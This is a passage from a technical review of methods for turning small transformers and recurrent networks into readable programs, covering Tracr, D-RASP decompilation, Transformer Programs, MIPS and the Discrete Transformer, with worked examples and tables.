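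The 73% may also overstate the decompiler's ability because the test programs were random. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program on all 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were textual duplicates. Baker noticed that his own random programs, especially the longer ones, often gave nearly the same output for every input. A decompiler could get some random programs right by learning which functions are common, and Thurnherr and Riesen give no baseline for that strategy.

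### Compiled models as test cases

Even without decompiling them, researchers can use compiled models to catch interpretability methods that give wrong answers. For example, if a researcher detects a variable in a layer with a linear probe, they can check whether the compiler put it there. Lindner and colleagues note that others have already used Tracr to evaluate an automatic method for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

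*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the projects that have made more test cases of this kind. In TracrBench, a language model writes the RASP programs and Tracr compiles them. ALTA is a related compiler that adds loops, and InterpBench is another test bed of networks with known mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count. Sun and Toneva then used a technique from InterpBench to make 100 variants of each resulting transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same procedure. They used these variants to test a method for deciding whether two models share an interpretation.

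### Why success may not transfer

Compiled weights are mostly zeros, while Thurnherr and Riesen describe trained weights as dense and unstructured. In a compiled model, each variable has its own place in the residual stream, and attention is either spread equally over selected positions or absent. Trained networks represent many features in overlapping directions, and a language model's components often just make some tokens more or less likely, which RASP cannot express.

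Tracr's compiled weights look tidy partly because of the coordinates used to represent them. Because the models have no layer normalisation, a researcher could apply any rotation to the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model would produce exactly the same outputs by the same procedure, but most of the zeros in its weights would be gone. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotation as a simple way to make compiled models harder to read. A decompiler trained only on unrotated weights would probably fail on rotated ones, even though the program is the same.

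Training a compiled model can also change the procedure it uses. To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only a single matrix and penalised differences from the original model's output at every layer. A model that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to `x` worked as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original stored each token's target position as a category, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a number. So even this limited training made the source program an unreliable description of how the model works.

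Baker went further and trained all the weights of new transformers from scratch to imitate compiled ones. The new model has to match the compiled model's output after each block, which preserves the program's division into steps. This is therefore still an easier setting than ordinary training, which uses only inputs and correct answers.

For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". A method that fails on compiled models could still work on trained ones, since it may rely on properties that compiled models lack. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler is also hard to scale, because it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

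### Language models as readers of weights

In 2026, researchers began giving trained weights directly to general-purpose language models. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, more attempts, and grading rules fixed in advance. Many of the networks were game-playing policies or image generators, but three of the experiments used transformers.

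The clearest result came from small models that predict text one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues trained one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters, then gave Astra only the four middle blocks of each, without the tables that link vectors to characters. Astra identified the training language in all six attempts and listed exactly the heads the researchers had measured as copying heads. On Kundu's models, Claude included the measured copying head in its list in all 15 attempts, but it answered "English" every time, which was right for only one of the three models.

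Copying heads are easier to find because they leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. In a well-known mechanism, one head marks each position with the token before it. A head in a later layer uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Multiplying the two heads' matrices can reveal the connection without running the model, and Claude had Python available for such calculations. Claude thus located part of a rule in a trained transformer, though not a whole program. The middle blocks contain no comparably direct pattern that identifies the language, and Kundu concludes that Claude relied on prior expectations instead.

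Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same weakness with image classifiers, which were not transformers. When he changed the order of a classifier's outputs, Claude still separated vehicles from animals correctly but named the individual classes according to the usual order.

In a second transformer experiment, the task was to tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, had been fine-tuned to be sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts from weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs when it could see attention patterns on prompts it had written. Claude was right in all six attempts from weights alone, but Kundu had given Claude the vocabulary and the embedding table, so the results don't show which of the two is better at interpreting weights.

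The third experiment allowed a limited number of runs of the network, so it did not test reading alone. The task was to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that two MLP layers wrote into the residual stream. Removing that direction raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing only the output end of the network. It rescaled the final normalisation, which makes sampling more random, and adjusted the output scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone brought the MATH-500 score to about 21%. Because two quite different edits had similar effects, a successful repair is weak evidence that the editor found the original cause.

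Language models can also be fine-tuned to read raw weights. Ahmed describes such models, called Weight Oracles, which simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out tests. Ordinary code handles the steps that involve no weights. However, a model that can simulate a network may not be able to state the network's rule.

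## Programs read from the weights of ordinarily trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small GPT-2-style models that they had trained in the ordinary way, rather than compiler-built networks like those in the previous section. Their method first rewrites a model's entire computation as a program, which can be millions of lines long. It then deletes and simplifies lines as long as the program's outputs stay close to the model's. In a conference talk, Huang and colleagues describe it as the first method they know of for converting naturally trained transformers to RASP.

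### The language D-RASP

The programs are written in a dialect called D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"). Every program starts with two variables that each hold a vector at every position. The vector `token(i)` has one entry for each vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The vector `pos(i)` has one entry for each position the model can handle, with a 1 in entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else.

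Programs build further variables with four operations. `select` takes a query variable $v_q$ and a key variable $v_k$ and uses a matrix $A$ to score every pair of positions:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

A simpler version, $\alpha(i,s) = b\,v_k(s)$, ignores the query. `aggregate` adds up one or more of these selectors, applies a softmax over the positions up to $i$, and averages another variable $w$ under the resulting weights:

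$$v(i) = \sum_{s\le i} a_{i,s}\,w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_1(i,s)+\dots+\alpha_p(i,s))}{\sum_{s'\le i}\exp(\alpha_1(i,s')+\dots+\alpha_p(i,s'))}$$

If the list of selectors is empty, every position gets the same weight. `element_wise_op` can apply any function $f$ to the vectors at one position. `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give each vocabulary item a score. The program adds up these scores and applies a softmax. If several next symbols can be correct, it instead applies a sigmoid, which gives each symbol its own probability of being correct.

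Selectors in D-RASP contain numbers instead of only true and false, as in the original RASP, so D-RASP can express the uneven attention of a trained head. The matrices are also easier to read than raw weights. When `token` is both query and key, $A$ has a row for each query token and a column for each key token, so a reader can look up how strongly `c` attends to `a`. Individual entries of the residual stream usually have no such meaning.

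### Rewriting the transformer exactly

Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ stand for `token(i)` and `pos(i)`, $E$ holds the token embeddings and $P$ the position codes. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ computes its attention score from two such sums, so the score splits into four terms (with the constant $\sqrt d$ absorbed into the matrices):

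$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s + P p_s) = t_i^\top A_1 t_s + t_i^\top A_2\, p_s + p_i^\top A_3\, t_s + p_i^\top A_4\, p_s$$

Here $A_1 = E^\top Q^\top K E$, $A_2 = E^\top Q^\top K P$, $A_3 = P^\top Q^\top K E$ and $A_4 = P^\top Q^\top K P$. Each term is one `select`. For example, if a head always attends to the preceding position, nearly all of its score comes from $A_4$, which pairs positions with positions.

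The head's output splits in the same way. One `aggregate` averages `token`, another averages `pos`, and fixed matrices turn these two averages into what the head adds to the stream. The next layer treats the averages as additional variables, and the construction repeats. After the last layer, every variable gets its own `project`. Huang and colleagues prove that, on one condition, the resulting program computes exactly what the transformer computes.

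The condition concerns layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction can be done to each term of a sum separately, but the division can't, because the standard deviation depends on all the terms together. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a learned constant. Baroni and others had earlier fine-tuned language models as large as GPT-2 XL to run without the division, and found little loss in performance. Whether a model tolerates the change has to be tested, and in these experiments it determined most of the outcomes.

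The program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Suppose every layer has four heads. The program begins with two variables, and each head adds a new version of each, making ten. Huang and colleagues also try to split the MLP into a separate function of each variable, which doubles the total to twenty. Every layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, and 2,000 enter the fourth layer. Because `select` works on pairs of variables, that layer alone needs $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, selectors. A four-layer model's program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model. The width of the residual stream doesn't affect these numbers.

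Any GPT-2-style model that tolerates the change to layer normalisation has such a program, whatever it has learned. So, as with abstract state machines, the existence of a program is not evidence that the model has learned an algorithm, and the program is informative only if it is short.

### Making the program short

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection between components. Closing a gate replaces whatever the connection carried with a constant vector, identical at every position and for every input, so no information gets through. Training adjusts the gates, the constants and the layer-normalisation multipliers together to minimise

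$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{pruned model}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a connection. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches the original model less well. The researchers tried many values of $\lambda$ and kept the shortest program that still matched well enough.

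To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs. They then expand the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those. Finally, they split the surviving attention scores into terms like the four above and prune again.

Next, they try to replace each remaining matrix with a pattern from a small library. The pattern `k==q` attends to positions whose key equals the query, and `k==q-1`, applied to positions, attends to the preceding one. Others attend to every position equally, to a special token such as the start token, or more strongly to later items. A separate library for MLPs includes "harden", which puts a 1 at a vector's largest entry and 0 everywhere else. They keep a matrix pattern only if the program's match with the original model remains at least 95% as high as it was after pruning.

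Operations often match no pattern in the library. In the published programs, library patterns replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. If a matrix matches no library pattern, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person reads the result as a heat map. An MLP that matches no pattern remains a learned function, which a person interprets from sample inputs and outputs.

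Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must have the same most probable token as the model at every position that counted in training. For formal languages, it must allow the same set of next symbols at every position. This standard is demanding for long outputs, where one mismatch is enough to fail the input, but much looser for tasks with a one-token answer, where the program may differ from the model on up to 10% of answers.

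### Which models could be decompiled

The models had one, two or four layers and at most four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. As in the binary successor experiments, they randomly shifted the positions of training inputs so that the model would also learn the later position codes. A model counted as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs of length 101 to 150 entirely right. For each task, the main results use the model that generalized best.

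| | Length-generalizing | Decompiled | Not length-generalizing | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were parity, binary addition, and copying strings of two symbols that repeat freely. Decompilation failed for five languages in which the model did generalise, each time because linear layer normalisation changed the model's behaviour too much. One of these is the language of brackets nested up to depth three, although the method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve.

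When decompilation worked, the programs became drastically shorter. The programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines came from two models trained to find the most frequent character in a string, and both shrank to three lines. Leaving out a special setting for the start and separator tokens, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
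```

As Bakalova (2026) explains in a blog post with the same title as the paper, line 1 averages all the tokens so far, which gives each character's share of the input. Line 2 uses these shares directly as scores. When `o b r o` appears between a start token and a separator, `o` has a share of 2/6 and `b` and `r` have 1/6 each, so the answer is `o`.

Huang and colleagues also retrained a model for each of the eight tasks with ten random seeds. On the most-frequent-character task, pruning the ten models left seven different sets of components, but all ten yielded the same program. A program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step, so models that implement the same procedure with different components can yield the same program.

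### Brackets nested up to depth four

The next example uses `a` as an opening bracket and `b` as a closing one. After each symbol, the model has to give every symbol that could come next, including the end token. The program extracted from a one-layer model is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
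```

Line 1 again computes shares. Nothing in the library matched the function in line 2, so Huang and colleagues inspected its outputs on sample inputs and described it with three conditions. Writing $\#$ for the share of a token:

- `a` is allowed when $\#a - \#b < 4\cdot\#\text{start}$;
- `b` is allowed when $\#a > \#b$;
- the end token is allowed when $\#a = \#b$.

The start token appears once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens so far. The program uses this share to turn averages back into counts, as the RASP letter counter did. The table traces the program on `a a b` and on `a a a a`, which shows the depth limit.

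| Input so far | Shares of start, `a`, `b` | `a` next? | `b` next? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 0 | yes (0 < 4) | no | yes |
| `a` | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | yes (1/2 < 2) | yes | no |
| `a a` | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | yes (2/3 < 4/3) | yes | no |
| `a a b` | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | yes (1/4 < 1) | yes | no |
| `a a a a` | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | no (4/5 = 4/5) | yes | no |

After `a a b`, one bracket is still open. The next symbol can open another (`a`) or close that one (`b`), but the string can't end yet.

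After $n$ tokens, a single open bracket changes $\#a - \#b$ by only $1/n$, so the learned function has to separate closer values as strings get longer. This may be why the model's accuracy fell from 100% on inputs of up to 100 symbols to 98.3% on inputs of 101 to 150, although nobody tested that explanation.

The program also ignores order. The inputs `a b` and `b a` have the same shares of `a` and `b`, so the program gives the same predictions after both and wrongly allows the string to end after `b a`. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a handwritten program for the same language that avoids this error. It checks that the number of open brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end. Checking every earlier position requires a second round of counting, which the extracted program doesn't have.

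It may not need one, because Huang and colleagues trained and tested these models only on valid strings, which never begin with `b`. The program disallows `b` as a first symbol, but its 99% match with the model doesn't measure what the model does after an invalid start. The automata that Adriaensen and Maene extracted from models trained only on valid strings had the same limitation. For the language of all 1s, the D-RASP program is a single line that makes the same prediction at every step, much like Adriaensen and Maene's one-state machine.

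The models for depths two and twelve used the same basic algorithm but weighted `a` and `b` unequally in the average, a possibility that Wen and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. Later lines of the programs have to correct for this, and the depth-twelve program is 14 lines long.

### Copying, sorting and counting

A two-layer model copies strings with no repeated tokens by using an induction head, the two-head copying mechanism from the previous section. The method found this mechanism automatically. Suppose the input is `c a b` and the model has just written `c`. The first head has stored `c` at the position holding `a`, so the second head finds that position and copies `a`. The model also has a preference for the end token, which takes effect when no lookup gives a clear answer.

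If `c` appeared twice, the second head would find two matches. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on strings in which single tokens can repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does, and extracted two different programs from the same training run. At step 3,300, the model used one selector to match the current token and another to match the token before it. Adding the two scores gives the highest total to the position that satisfies both. The same effect prevents Tracr from combining selectors with "or". By the end of training, an MLP instead combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. Accuracy had hardly changed, so further training can make a correct description of a model outdated without visibly changing the model's performance.

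The sorting program needs only one layer. For the input `10 15 4 9`, the separator attends most to the smallest number, 4. After that, each number attends most to the smallest number larger than itself, so 4 leads to 9, then 10, then 15. The attention matrix has its highest entries where the key is slightly larger than the query. An MLP then picks out the largest entry of the attention-weighted average. No number is larger than 15, so attention spreads out after it, and the MLP responds to a spread-out average by favouring the end token. This procedure differs from the two-layer sorting program in RASP. It works because the model can use its last output as a marker of how far it has got.

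In the counting task, the input `12 16` should produce `12 13 14 15 16`. One projection matrix acts as a lookup table that maps each whole number to the next, so the model avoids the carries that caused trouble in binary. Attention determines where to start and stop. Some languages have even simpler programs. If the letters `a` to `e` must appear in alphabetical order, each at least once, the current letter determines which letters can follow, and the program uses no attention.

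### The length-generalization conjecture

These experiments grew out of a theory about when transformers generalise to longer inputs. As Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues recount, Zhou and others conjectured in 2024 that a transformer does so exactly when the task has a short program in a suitable version of RASP. In 2025, Huang and others made this precise with C-RASP, a dialect whose basic operation is counting. Its programs can count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare sums of these counts. For example, a one-line program can check whether there are more `a`s than `b`s.

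They proved that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers generalise on every task with a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this model as a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converges to one algorithm. The theorem does not give a training length that is sufficient in practice, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues later proved that no general formula can. Even for C-RASP programs with two levels of counting, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

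The behavioural evidence is still strong. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They then trained GPT-2 models without position codes on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. In tests on strings of up to 500 symbols, accuracy on languages in C-RASP stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length, while accuracy on the others usually collapsed soon after 50. For each language, they searched for the settings that generalised best, tried up to 1,000 random initialisations and plotted the best successful run. This search makes the failures more convincing, but the successes show only that some training run generalises, and a typical run may not.

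None of this establishes what happens inside a model, which could generalise on a task that has a short program and still compute its answers in some other way. Decompilation addresses that possibility directly. Huang and colleagues also prove that D-RASP programs can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP if they round their intermediate values, use matrices of a certain form and do not use `pos`. The extracted programs for finding the most frequent character and for balanced brackets consist of the kind of counting that the theory describes.

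The results support the conjecture's claim about mechanism, at least for models that generalise on simple tasks. But generalising and being decompilable are less closely connected than the main results suggest. In the experiments with ten seeds, none of the models for three interleaved majority votes generalised, yet the method decompiled two of them. All ten models for copying strings with unique pairs generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. A model that doesn't generalise may still be decompilable because a shortcut, such as always copying three letters, can also be a short program.

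Part of the connection also comes from how the test works. Programs have to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a model that doesn't generalise gives erratic answers that no short program could reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond 100. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three. They still could not decompile the other three, which is better evidence that those models had learned something complicated.

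### Interpreting failures and mismatches

Huang and colleagues regard the failure to decompile a model that doesn't generalise as a finding about the model rather than a defect of the method. Some independent evidence supports this. When they kept the original layer normalisation instead of using a linear approximation, most of the models that had failed still couldn't be pruned to a small number of connections, so the approximation was not the only obstacle.

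But the same reading can't be applied to every failure. The depth-three bracket model was correct on all test lengths, and programs for depths two and four show that the task has a short solution. Either the model solves the task in an unusual way or the method missed an ordinary program, and the experiment doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss short programs but consider this uncommon. Testing it on models with known programs would show how often it misses them, but Tracr's models would be of limited use because they have no layer normalisation, the step that caused all five failures on generalising languages.

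The threshold for a successful decompilation also allows a program to differ from its model on up to 10% of inputs, which is a lot if the mismatches fall on a rare but important kind of input. A program for binary successor, for example, could be wrong on every all-ones number and still match on nearly all inputs. Replacing learned parts with library patterns can also lower the match below the 90% threshold. The final programs for one interleaved-majority model and one counting model match on only 80% and 86% of inputs, although other models for the same tasks yielded programs above 90%.

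A match score also applies only to the program that was run. The 99% match for depth-four brackets was measured with the learned function still in the program, so it doesn't show how accurately the three conditions describe that function. Replacing the function with the conditions and measuring the match again would be a simple way to check them, and they are the part of the account readers are most likely to remember.

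The method also depends on position codes like GPT-2's, while current language models mostly use other schemes. This dependence is clearest in the program extracted for the language of strings with an even number of `a`s. The program finds the position of the start token, and a learned function compares it with the current position to decide whether the string may end. This works for positions the model has learned but, unlike comparing shares, can't be extended to new ones. Many of the other programs don't use `pos`, so the same approach might work for models with different position codes.

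Each decompiled model was small and trained on one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model, which has to handle grammar, facts and much else, could be reduced to a short program. They consider it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular subtasks, since other researchers have found induction heads in pretrained models.

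## Transformers trained to be converted into code

The decompiler in the previous section took ordinarily trained models as input and failed on some of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting the architecture so that each component corresponds to a piece of code, training the model on examples, and then writing out the code. The conversion always succeeds with the strictest designs, but the restrictions can lead to worse solutions, and exact code can still be too long to follow.

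### Transformer Programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced this strategy. Its networks, called Transformer Programs, use operations modelled on RASP's. As in Tracr's compiled models, every variable has its own entries in the residual stream. Most variables are categorical, with $k$ possible values, and each component appends a new variable to the stream.

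An attention head has three selectors, which pick one variable each to serve as query, key and value. A learned table pairs every possible query value with exactly one key value. The head attends to the nearest position whose key has the paired value, or to the start token if there is none, and copies the value variable from that position. Attention is hard, meaning that a single position gets all the weight, so the result is always one of the $k$ categories rather than a blend.

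Other heads count matching positions instead of copying from one. The MLPs act as lookup tables, usually with two input variables, which gives 64 rows when $k=8$. Only the classifier that scores the possible answers keeps ordinary real-valued weights.

A small example uses strings of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. The answer is the number that followed the same letter earlier, so `a1b2b2a` should give 1. A network with one head in each of two layers learned this perfectly. In words, its program is:

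```
head 1: attend to the preceding position and copy its token
head 2: if the current token is a letter, find the nearest position
        where head 1 copied that letter, and copy the token there
```

This is another induction head, but here researchers didn't have to search for it. In the actual Python code, head 1 has a separate branch for each position (`if q_position in {3}: return k_position == 2`), so the program is undefined for inputs longer than those in training.

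Gradient descent can't directly adjust all-or-nothing choices like these. Friedman, Wettig and Chen therefore used Gumbel-Softmax, which gives each option a trainable score $z_i$, adds random noise $g_i$, and computes

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((z_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

At a high temperature $\tau$, a head reads a mixture of several variables. As training lowers the temperature, the mixture approaches a single variable. If two options have noisy scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 58% of the weight at a temperature of 3 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. After training, the program uses the highest-scoring option.

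The best programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and led by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and a larger vocabulary. Friedman, Wettig and Chen mainly blame training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks that the restricted networks failed to learn. But the program did better than a standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news stories, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 compared with 70.5.

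The code is often less informative than in the induction example. A sorting program of about 300 lines contains a head that checks for a 1 at early output positions and for a 4 at late ones. If the digit is present, its score at that position increases. Many such score increases together produce the right answer more than 99% of the time, but they don't form a sorting procedure that a person would recognise. Friedman, Wettig and Chen suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of separate features instead of single algorithms.

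### What the code reveals about errors

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks. They scored complete answers as well as single tokens, which made a large difference on the harder tasks. These are results for the best network on each:

| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
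| Counting occurrences | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

A counting program with a perfect test score still made an error. The task is to replace each value with the number of times it occurs, so seven copies of `4` should become seven 7s, but the program wrote seven 6s. Its code counts the seven occurrences correctly, but its list of possible answers comes from the training data and stops at 6. Like the all-ones numbers in binary successor, seven copies of one value was a legal input too rare to appear in a random sample.

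Another network with the same architecture failed on 42 inputs, all containing a value that occurred six or seven times. Since 6 was already a possible answer, the missing label explains only some of these failures. Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts and retrained five networks. Each one was correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

Frequency ranking shows how much harder long programs are to understand. For the input `1 3 4 3 4 4 4`, the values in order of frequency are `4 3 1`, but one program output `4 4 1`. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to an operation that correctly counts four 4s. Without that operation's contribution, the classifier scores 3 slightly above 4, 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4. This explains the error completely, but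 nobody has recovered the program's overall ranking method from its more than 2,000 lines.

Converting mixtures into single choices can also destroy a good solution. During one addition run, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. Continuing to lower the temperature gave the network time to adjust, but it finished at only 56.1%. A high score during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the extracted program will be accurate.

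### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) aims to improve both the training and the components. Its training method moves gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to a version of sparsemax, a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 73% and 27%, while sparsemax gives 100% and 0%. The paper also lets a head blend its table of matches with a continuous score, and adds position information to the numerical variables.

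On frequency ranking, token accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% and program length fell from 1,334 lines to 894, counting each active component of the program as a line. The question-classification program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. The new training method accounted for much of the shortening but not the gain in accuracy. Used alone on frequency ranking, it produced a 920-line program with 73.6% accuracy, lower than the original program's.

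The largest reported gain was on double histogram, the task of counting how many different values share each value's frequency. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but this is less convincing because Friedman, Wettig and Chen had reported 98.4% for their best program on the same task. Results also depend heavily on the random starting point. Lee and colleagues found that the share of complete answers correct ranged from 32% to 97.5% across five runs of the original method. When they reimplemented the adaptive changes for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, although their implementation may differ from the original in important ways. The blended attention is also somewhat less readable, because a continuous score is harder to state as an if-then rule than a table of matches.

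### Extracting programs from recurrent networks

Lookup tables are a clumsy way to express arithmetic. Another line of work uses symbolic regression to try to recover formulas. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula, favouring simple ones.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, applied this idea to recurrent networks with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS recovers the function $f$ that updates the network's hidden state and the function $g$ that computes the output from that state. It first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly. The weights usually still look random because the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream in Tracr's models. MIPS chooses coordinates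 that make the matrices simple and rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers. On the task of summing the last five inputs, this step turned code full of constants like 480 and −187 into code that stores five numbers and adds them.

MIPS next makes the hidden states discrete. Suppose a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values equal $1.5n+0.2$ for $n = 1, 2, 4, 5$, and the network is probably storing the integer $n$. In other networks the states form $2^b$ clusters, which MIPS treats as $b$ bits. The functions $f$ and $g$ then become tables over integers or bits, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to find short formulas that reproduce them.

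A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters of hidden states, which correspond to an output digit `a` and a carry `b`. With `c` and `d` as the next two input digits and `^` as exclusive or, MIPS produced this update:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

This is the addition method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove it correct for all binary numbers. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that the networks had learned. It failed when noise put a few wrong entries into a table, or when a network stored a continuous quantity, as in the majority-vote tasks.

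### The Discrete Transformer

A transformer has no single hidden state to cluster. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed the Discrete Transformer so that symbolic regression could work on it anyway. Every variable in its residual stream is a single number. Each component selects the numbers it needs, computes one new number and appends it:

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}},\tau)\,h, \qquad h' = (h,\ o)$$

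Here $h$ is the current list of numbers, $u$ holds the selected inputs, and $o$ is the component's output. The function $S$ is the mixture of Gumbel-Softmax and sparsemax from Adaptive Transformer Programs. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, by which point each row of $W_{\text{read}}$ should select one number. The loss generally falls before the selections settle, so the network first reaches a solution that uses mixtures of variables and later selects particular ones.

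Each attention head compares a query number with the key numbers at other positions, using a learned encoding of each number and a bonus that depends on distance, and then copies one number unchanged. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, each reading two numbers and returning one. The model's answer is a weighted sum of everything in the final stream.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues then recover a program in four steps:

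1. They drop variables whose weight in the final sum is close to zero.
2. They test each head for two patterns. A fixed-offset head puts most of its attention a constant number of positions back. A windowed-extremum head attends to the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.
3. They record each MLP's inputs and outputs and give them to PySR, a symbolic-regression program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection.
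4. They start from the final sum and replace each variable with its formula or copying rule, working backwards until only input tokens remain.

Some heads match neither pattern. On the benchmark tasks, these heads had negligible influence or fed into nothing else, so leaving them out did no harm. For tasks that need other kinds of attention, a researcher has to add more patterns.

### A worked example

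In the task `parity_last2`, the model outputs 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted program has two heads that both copy the preceding bit, and one useful MLP. After merging the duplicate heads, it reads:

```
prev = the bit one position back
V3   = 3.57*(prev - 0.41)*(cur - 0.41) - 0.61
out  = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*cur + 0.17*prev
```

There are only four cases:

| `prev` | `cur` | `V3` | `out` | Correct answer |
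|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0 |

The small deviations come from printing the coefficients to two decimal places. Multiplying out gives roughly $0.99\,x_t+0.99\,x_{t-1}-2.00\,x_t x_{t-1}+0.01$, where $x_t$ is the current bit. Rounding these coefficients to the nearest integer gives $x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$, an exact formula for the task.

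PySR's formula doesn't establish that the MLP multiplies its inputs, because PySR had only four distinct input pairs to fit, and many formulas agree on those. The absolute difference $|x_t-x_{t-1}|$ also gives 0, 1, 1, 0, but for inputs 2 and 1 it gives 1, while PySR's formula gives −1. If the MLP uses the activation $\max(0,\cdot)$, it can't compute a product exactly over a whole range of inputs, because its output is piecewise linear. The method examines the network's internals to find the connections between components but treats each MLP as a black box, so the formula for a component describes its behaviour on the data.

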